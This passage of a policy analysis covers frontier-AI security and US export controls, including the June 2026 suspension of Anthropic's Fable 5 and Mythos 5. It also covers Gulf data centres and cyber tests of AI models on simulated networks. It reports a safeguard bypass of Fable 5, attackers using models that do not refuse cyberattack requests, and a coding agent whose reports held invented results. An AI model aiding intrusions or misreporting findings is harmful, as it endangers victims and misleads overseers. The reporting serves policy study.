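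techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. But the article also notes that Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed training for more than a month to protect its weights. False statements in a share filing carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, even if outsiders can't tell how much safer it has made the weights.

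Competition discourages companies from strengthening security on their own. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that an AI company would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, but all of the harm from falling behind less careful rivals. He thinks no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Building facilities that can do both would cost tens of billions of dollars and probably require government help. Nevo proposes developing the security technology now without requiring companies to use all of it, so that the United States could raise security quickly if it had to. This would avoid slowing research immediately, but a model could still be stolen in the meantime.

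Any coalition of middle powers that built its own frontier model would face the same problem. It would have to share the work among several countries while keeping the weights from American, Chinese and Russian spies. If spies stole the weights, the coalition would have paid for a model that its rivals got almost free.

Independent testing would show much more about the risk than anonymous ratings do. Nevo wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every three months in realistic exercises, some using an insider's credentials. If such a team repeatedly failed to get a company's weights, that would be good evidence that the company could stop attackers of similar skill. The details would have to stay secret, but the government could publish the security level each company had reached.

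Amodei has also proposed giving independent evaluators access to companies and requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. A disclosure law would be most useful if it covered failed attempts and stolen research secrets as well as stolen weights, because those reports would show who was trying and how close they had come. Companies couldn't report intrusions they had missed, so inspectors would also need to search the companies' networks.

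## Can access be bought, and can the seller take it back?

An outsider with money can buy access to a frontier model from an American company, buy AI chips, rent chips in someone else's data centre, or host a data centre for an American company. The US government has some control over all four, and in June 2026 it showed how quickly it could end access to a model. The table shows the position in early December.

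| Purchase | Who may buy | Main check | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Customers in most countries; only vetted organisations for the least restricted versions | The customer's identity and purpose | The developer, or the US government by order |
| Rented compute | Most companies; large rentals to Chinese firms need an American licence | Who ultimately owns the customer | The data centre's owner, its government or Washington |
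| Chips | Most allied buyers without a licence; buyers in the Gulf, Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries usually need one | Where the chips will go and who will use them | Washington can refuse the next shipment |
| A data centre hosted for an American company | States that satisfy Washington on security | Safeguards against Chinese access | The tenant, or Washington through chip licences |

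### The June 2026 cut-off

At the start of June, allied access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, was growing. Anthropic had given the model to about 50 organisations in April through its Glasswing programme. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, based in more than 15 countries. These countries include India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join.

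A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two newer models. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

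The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) instead called the method a narrow bypass that had exposed a few minor flaws, all already known.

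Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company later tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the finding is correct, the order cut allied customers off from an American product and did not stop anyone from getting the disputed capability.

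On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners.

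The restored Fable 5 had a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing for testing, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Foreign customers had to accept the outcome without having taken part in the negotiation.

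OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 without receiving an export order. At the government's request, it launched the model in late June to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says this restricted release lasted two weeks and that nobody published the criteria for choosing the customers. OpenAI called it a short-term step towards wider availability. For a foreign company outside the group, the restriction had much the same effect as a ban, but the company had no order to challenge.

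### A new use of export law

American export law was written mainly for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the June order applied to Anthropic's staff. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

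Export law is hard to apply to a model that runs on a developer's servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be controlling. The first is the weights, the clearest case, but ordinary users never receive them. The second is dangerous output, such as code for a cyberattack, which could count as controlled technical information. The third is any use of the running model, for which he finds the legal basis doubtful. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access to controlled technology under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

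The department's earlier advice supports the same conclusion. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the department told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. One of the two provisions cited in the June letter concerns the risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That risk hardly seems to justify requiring a licence for every Canadian.

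Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, filed the first lawsuit over the order on 23 June. According to War on the Rocks, it argued that no law authorized the order, including an emergency-powers act that exempts informational materials. The department lifted the controls a week later. HSF Kramer advises other companies that negotiating may bring quicker and better results than suing. If developers take that advice, courts will have few chances to decide how far the power extends.

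The process was also quick because few people had to agree to it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told Congress in July that other departments hadn't reviewed the letter and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). Export licences normally involve the departments of State, Defense and Energy. An ally counting on support from the State Department could therefore have found that the department hadn't been consulted.

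### How allies took it

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the order at first exempted no allies and that the government published no criteria for it. Existing plans for supplier failure didn't cover the case, because Anthropic was willing and technically able to provide the service but legally forbidden to.

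Some of the anger was about Canadians losing access to the models while loopholes still let the chips behind them go to China, a complaint aired in *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast (Schneider, 2026). CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, including Chinese developers of open-weight models, and that the damage to America's reputation will be hard to undo.

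If many customers did leave, Anthropic was hardly affected, because demand for its models still exceeded its computing capacity this autumn. A company may resent the cut-off and still prefer the best model for everyday work, since a 19-day interruption does it less harm than using a worse model all year. That reasoning doesn't hold for a power grid operator or an army, because the interruption might come during an attack.

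### What a foreign customer can rely on now

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described it as a licensing system in practice. Conner couldn't tell which models it covered or whether it stopped American companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

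Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the "voluntary" process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a separate White House accord in September, which asked developers to accept outside evaluators and oversight by a committee of their boards. That accord concerns the safety of the models and doesn't promise anyone access to them.

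Access also depends on the developer, which can change who is eligible with each release. Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a wider group than the one that first received Mythos 5. But a ministry can't look up whether it will be allowed to use the next model. For chips, there are now published rules, and a buyer can check how they apply to it.

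### From country tiers to the November rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide plan for AI chips. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap on imported computing power. The framework also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have made each country's rank public and fairly stable, but allies in the middle tier objected strongly to their rank.

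The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework. For the next 18 months it did not adopt a general replacement and made decisions country by country, and sometimes company by company. It also relaxed some controls on China. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

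A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally abolished most of the old framework, including the category for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Oddly, the government deleted this published control on the weights of frontier models a few months after it had used a private letter to restrict even access to two of those models.

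Companies with headquarters in the United States can receive chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil without the licence the rule otherwise requires, though monthly reports are due on the shipments, as the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Similarly, the United Arab Emirates' two main compute companies must become US companies by next April or start applying for licences. Both rules let computing power spread to more countries but keep much of it under American ownership.

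The Commerce Department may add other countries to the list of five. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and have their companies blacklisted.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a central figure of 140,000, about two-thirds as many as SpaceXAI has in its Colossus 1 data centre. The range is wide because the trade leaves few records, and the estimate is now two years old. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the grey market has since been growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it.

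Enforcement has been uneven. By July the bureau had added no organisations to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Meanwhile, it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

Renting computing capacity abroad has probably mattered at least as much to China as smuggling chips, and much of it was legal. If about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity comes from foreign data centres, a ban on shipping chips to China leaves a large gap. The November rule is meant to close that gap. It came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy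 response to the scandal.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the rule restricts chip shipments, the US government doesn't have to argue that renting out a computer is an export. The rule also covers computing that someone else uses to train or supply models for those companies, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

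The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full power. Renting that many for a year costs about $13 million, at $2 an hour for each chip. The limit is enough for eleven clusters of the size that Moonshot recommends for its Kimi K3 model. But Grok 4's training run, the largest whose size is publicly known, took roughly 550 million chip-hours, and 750 chips would need more than 80 years to repeat it. Under the limit, a Chinese company can therefore run strong models abroad but can't train a frontier model there.

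Data centres have to find out who their customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says suppliers should record those checks, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns a customer directly or indirectly. If a data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that the government will decide applications case by case.

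Some host countries are adding their own checks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That should help officials spot large, unexplained clusters.

All these checks cover who owns the customer and how much computing it uses, and they weren't designed to find out what a small customer is doing. A criminal group that wanted 64 chips for a weekend would be far below the limit, so whether it got them would depend mostly on how carefully the hosting company vetted its clients.

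### The Gulf bargain

The Gulf states can offer more land, power and money than most other countries that want to host American data centres. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus there that would eventually draw five gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build, and at that rate the whole campus would cost about $190 billion. If it used as much power per chip as Colossus 1 does, it would run more than three million chips, about as many as Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. Newer chips each draw more power, so the campus would run fewer of them.

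The Emirates wouldn't control most of those chips. Reuters reported in 2025 that, under the preliminary terms, a fifth of the chips imported each year would go to Abu Dhabi's G42 and the rest to American companies. The Emirates also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones at home. OpenAI is due to use part of the first gigawatt.

Delivery has been much slower than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN of up to the equivalent of 35,000 top Nvidia chips each, but the first advanced chips didn't reach the Emirates until May 2026. Each allotment is about a sixth of what Colossus 1 holds, which would serve a government and many businesses well but wouldn't support a serious attempt to build frontier AI.

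The approvals came with requirements on security and reporting, and the American conditions are largely about China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei. Under the November rule, a Gulf data centre that uses American chips now needs Washington's permission to rent a large amount of computing to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips years ago for another purpose.

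Hosting gives these states some leverage through their tenants, but the June order showed that Washington will override even one of America's most valuable AI companies. Seizing the building wouldn't help much either, because the host couldn't easily maintain the machines and Washington would stop sending more.

War can also cut off access. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers who had kept copies abroad could do that, but a government that insisted on holding its data and models at home might have been unable to. Owning a national cluster outright does not remove this risk, so a small country in range of missiles has good reason to keep a second site with a trusted neighbour.

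After the strikes, insurers and lenders will also want more money for a five-gigawatt site in the Gulf that an enemy can hit with cheap drones, and American companies may prefer to spread their computing over several countries. That could benefit hosts such as Norway or Canada, which have the electricity and are far from the fighting.

### Why the powers sell at all

The United States sells access because it wants other countries to build on American technology before they build on Chinese technology. An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to put together export packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications from American companies. A government that buys a whole package gets a working system quickly but then finds it harder to replace any one part.

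In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chain for AI from minerals to finished chips. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the early participants, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January. Members with something scarce to contribute can expect better treatment from Washington. However, Japan and South Korea lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

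These aims conflict with keeping dangerous capability under control, and different parts of the government pursue them. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it promised to promote American technology around the world and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule's drafting. A buyer can't know which aim will take priority the next time they conflict.

Chinese companies publish their models' weights, which American companies mostly don't. This wins them users who can't or won't depend on an American service, and the case for Chinese models gets stronger each time the US government cuts off access to American ones. Companies outside China can also host these models and sell access without sending users' data to China.

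But Beijing may limit the offer. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so Beijing seems to want open-source releases to continue while gaining the power to block individual ones.

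The draft would most affect customers who want to hold a model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski think Beijing might become stricter if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests, which would create a risk for countries that rely on Chinese open models in case Washington cuts off their access to American ones.

### What the buyer keeps

An account on a foreign model gives its holder only permission to use it. In June that permission ended 90 minutes after the letter arrived, and a contract wouldn't have extended it, because no supplier can promise to break its own country's law. Accounts with several American developers wouldn't help if an order covered all their frontier models.

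The seller can also cut off rented compute, but a customer that trains or adapts a model on rented chips can keep the weights when it leaves. A country that expects to lose access later could use the chips to build its own model before then.

Buying chips comes closer to ownership. An order from Washington doesn't stop chips already running in Paris or Seoul, and they should work for several years. But American law still governs what their owner may do with them. The purchase would also be much less secure if governments required chips that could be disabled remotely, as Buterin and Forethought have each proposed for their own purposes.

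The only way for a country to buy lasting use of strong AI is to run open-weight models on chips it owns. This doesn't give it frontier AI, because every outsider still needs permission to use the newest models.

A binding promise of access could change this, and the next restriction would show whether such a promise holds. In June, the first exemptions took two weeks and went to American organisations. If allied governments keep their access from the first hour next time, they will have better reason to rely on what they buy.

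## What could a small state or a private group do with the capability?

The evidence about what a small state or private group could do with a frontier model, through an account or a stolen copy, is best for cyberattacks, because researchers can test models on simulated networks and investigators can study real break-ins. There is much less evidence about biological weapons and combat.

### What the cyber tests found

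The British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They gave it 41 recent flaws in a part of the Chrome browser and measured how far it could turn each one into a working attack. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's code on the victim's computer. They also tested K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over.

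| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that let the attacker run code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, out of 32 steps | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of The Last Ones in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

This gap matters more to a spy who wants one ministry's files, and so needs a model that works reliably, than to a gang that will accept any victim. With K3, the gang could attack a hundred networks as weak as The Last Ones and expect about ten successes. Open models are also improving quickly. GLM-5.2, the best of them a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks, whereas the institutes had to switch off the closed models' safeguards to measure what those models could do.

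The Last Ones is easier to break into than a real company's network in some ways. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers planted a route in. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would break in.

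AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardened cyber range, in all 23 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). As recently as March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported that no public model could finish a realistic simulated attack on a company.

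This test also lacked many of a real organisation's protections. Its machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

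Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found clearer limits when it tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. A very well-protected target may therefore still be out of reach for a model working alone. Neither result shows how much more a skilled person could achieve with the model's help.

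Most outsiders can't yet use these models without safeguards. AISI expects open-weight models with comparable cyber skills to appear in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026).

### What attackers have done so far

Real attackers have done well with weaker models. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations but got into only a few. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the group's operators had to check the model's work because its reports contained exaggerated findings and invented results. By Anthropic's account, a single criminal did more damage that year, using Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

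The best evidence from 2026 concerns ARTEX, a program that directs AI models through a cyberattack with little human help. A Chinese security engineer released it in July for authorised testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that a range of attackers had been using it since at least August. In one campaign, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft has also tracked a profit-seeking group based in Cambodia that uses ARTEX against banks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026).

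ARTEX works with many models, including Claude and GPT, but the FBI mostly found Chinese models on the machines attackers controlled, above all DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models. These were capable enough and didn't refuse requests that attackers presented as security testing. For these attackers, price and a lack of refusals mattered more than having the best model. Amazon also described a campaign in which attackers avoided paying by stealing access to other people's AI accounts, which they then used to search for more accounts to steal, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

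Some published figures exaggerate the damage. Several reports said that one ARTEX campaign had given attackers access to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) explains that this was the number of accounts the attackers tried to enter. Microsoft attributes that campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state, and Amazon suspected that groups linked to China carried out the account thefts, so neither case shows what a small state or private group can do without a great power's support.

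The evidence about smaller states is weaker. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese model in cyberattacks that shut down refrigeration in French supermarkets, but he offered no evidence that a Chinese model was involved, and Chinese state media denied it. Britain hasn't said who was behind the attack that disrupted its Department for Work and Pensions the same month. The clearest case is still the North Korean employment scheme that Anthropic described in 2025, in which workers used Claude to get and keep jobs at foreign technology companies, earning the regime money without having to break into a network.

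Victims reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase may reflect better detection or more willingness to report. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC found the recent attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that AI gave the attackers no new abilities. AI did make the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

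### When attackers gain the advantage

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so cheaper attacks don't necessarily favour attackers. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that an offence-defence balance exists only between a particular attacker and a particular defender. In her account, the main expense for both sides is the organisation and skill needed to manage complicated technology. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly. Causing precise physical damage is much more expensive. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost its makers far more than it cost Iran.

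ARTEX uses AI to do some of the work that used to require a team, so a small group can run several attacks at once. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, but people still have to test and install the fixes.

In the model of software flaws in Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. To see why, suppose in a simplified version that a system has 100 flaws, attackers find a share *a* of them, and defenders independently find and fix a share *d*. Attackers can then use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws.

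| Situation | Attackers find | Defenders find and fix | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides search a little | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Both search moderately | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| Both search thoroughly | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| An equipped gang attacks a poor state | 90% | 10% | 81 |
| The state gets equally good AI but fixes only a third of what it finds | 90% | 30% | 63 |

In this example, giving the poor state AI as good as the gang's removes fewer than a quarter of the usable flaws. The state would gain much more from fixing every flaw it found, which would leave the gang with nine usable flaws. The numbers are invented, and real searches aren't independent. Two sides using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender if it searches first and fixes the flaws quickly.

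In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone describe "trailing-edge" organisations that can't act quickly. They run old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. Many have avoided attack because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attacks on these minor targets profitable.

The Last Ones provides a rough example. If an expert's time is worth $50 an hour, a 20-hour attack costs $1,000, so a gang would ignore any victim likely to pay less. If an AI attempt costs $50, roughly what AISI paid for a long exercise with GLM-5.2, and succeeds one time in ten, as K3 did, each break-in would cost $500 on average. A model that cost the same per attempt but succeeded as often as the best closed models would reduce that to less than $100, and many more small hospitals and town councils would be worth attacking.

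A poor state has many such organisations, and some of them provide services the whole country needs. In April 2022 the ransomware gang Conti disabled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems without advanced AI, and the new president declared a national emergency the following month. A gang with today's models could attempt the same attack on several countries at once.

Haigh's advice to British organisations would help such a country too. He recommends fixing flaws within hours, removing unnecessary internet connections and taking old systems offline if nobody can maintain them. A country can do all this without a frontier model, but it needs staff that a poor government may not have. The British government has offered other countries AISI's expertise, which may help them more than access to a better model.

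### What a single discovery can be worth

Most of these attacks need only a good enough model, but the discoveries in cryptography announced this month show how valuable being first might be. Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects both bank payments and state secrets.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret, but said the findings weren't an immediate threat to the public. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), citing Axios, says the laboratories haven't broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technical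 director, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

If only one state had found such a weakness and could exploit it, it could read its rivals' messages until they found out, so it would have a strong reason to keep the weakness secret. It could also read messages it had recorded years earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already storing encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Better encryption would protect new messages but not those already recorded, so even a lead of a few months could provide useful intelligence for years.

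Two private companies made these discoveries, and unless the NSA had already made them, the companies knew something important about the world's security before any government did. They chose to tell Washington. The NSA then asked them to suspend the research, according to the New York Times, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) takes their joint statement as a sign that they are continuing. A company with different owners, or under a different government, might have sold the discoveries or kept them secret.

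An outsider who made the same discovery within two or three years could still find many important systems unprotected. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, but American and British officials have been aiming for the start of 2031. If exploiting the weaknesses takes a great deal of compute, as the Axios report suggests, a Gulf state could do it more easily than a gang. Poor countries would probably be among the last to change their encryption, so they would remain exposed longest.

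The replacement encryption seems sound for now. Anthropic published research on a method of breaking it, but found it far slower than existing methods at the key sizes people use, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

### Biological weapons and armed groups

Biological weapons could kill far more people than any of these cyberattacks, but the evidence that AI helps people make them is limited. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in December that her agency was tracking the risk of rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). She gave no example of anyone who had succeeded.

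In one of the few experiments run in a real laboratory, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. The AI users were no more likely to complete a set of tasks related to making a virus, although they seemed to do slightly better on some steps. This is evidence that written advice doesn't easily replace laboratory practice. But the models are more than a year old, and a study of novices is little guide to how much AI would help a trained biologist.

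Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors: how often people attempt attacks, how often those attempts succeed and how severe successful attacks are. They think AI-assisted planning will probably increase the first two, but they are less sure about severity because a good plan doesn't supply materials or a working laboratory. Since the factors multiply, AI that doubled both attempts and the success rate would quadruple the expected harm even if attacks became no deadlier.

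Armed groups can learn from wars as well as from models. Kempkey and her co-authors argue that fighters gain practical knowledge in a conflict that they can't get from downloaded software, such as how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop it. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Later reports said that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to train with drones, but the attacks had increased well before those reports. According to Kempkey and her co-authors, human skill has spread this way so far, but knowledge of AI hasn't.

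A small drone also can't carry the hardware to run a frontier model. Drones that steer themselves use much smaller, specialised models, which an armed group can obtain more easily. Frontier AI could help a small state more behind the lines, by sorting intelligence, planning supplies or writing software for its weapons. An army needs secure computers, good data and trained staff to use it this way, so a state with a capable army would gain more than a militia would.

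### Causing harm and gaining lasting power

It is much easier to do serious damage than to gain power that lasts once others respond. The ransomware gang Conti paralysed much of Costa Rica's government in the spring of 2022, but the government refused to pay and the gang had broken up by the summer. Its members went on to work for other gangs, so they were still a threat to victims after Conti broke up.

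The evidence supports a similar judgement about **criminal and armed groups** in general. AI already lets small gangs attack more victims for less money, and it could help a few people kill many others if the practical barriers to biological weapons fall. No case so far suggests that such groups can turn these abilities into lasting power. Police and intelligence agencies pursue them, and rival gangs can download the same models. Groups that already hold territory, such as the Mexican cartels, are a partial exception, because drones can help them keep it.

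**States with strong cyber forces but little compute** can gain more, because they can protect their hackers from arrest and use what they steal over many years. Better AI could help North Korea repeat thefts like the one from Bybit. Such thefts could pay for weapons and keep a sanctioned government in power, but they wouldn't give North Korea the productive economy or the chips it would need to compete with larger states.

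**Rich small states and middle powers** have less reason to cause damage openly, since they have cities, trade and alliances to lose. They could gain an advantage from espionage, especially if they broke an important form of encryption before others replaced it. But a state whose AI lags behind the frontier would usually exploit weaknesses that the leaders had already found and begun to fix. Such a state might gain more from better defences, which would make it harder to coerce and give no one a reason to retaliate.

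**Companies** have the strongest claim to a new kind of power, since two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, found weaknesses that governments around the world must now spend years repairing. But both companies already lead the field, and both consulted Washington about what to disclose and when. A newcomer that reached the frontier could make similar discoveries, though some government could still order it to hand them over.

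## Are many holders more dangerous than few, and can rules cover them?

A newcomer that trained its own frontier model would join the race between developers. People who only download or steal a model don't join the race, but some of them may misuse the model, a risk covered by the earlier calculation for many holders. Whether extra developers are also dangerous depends on how they change the behaviour of the developer that finishes first.

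### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

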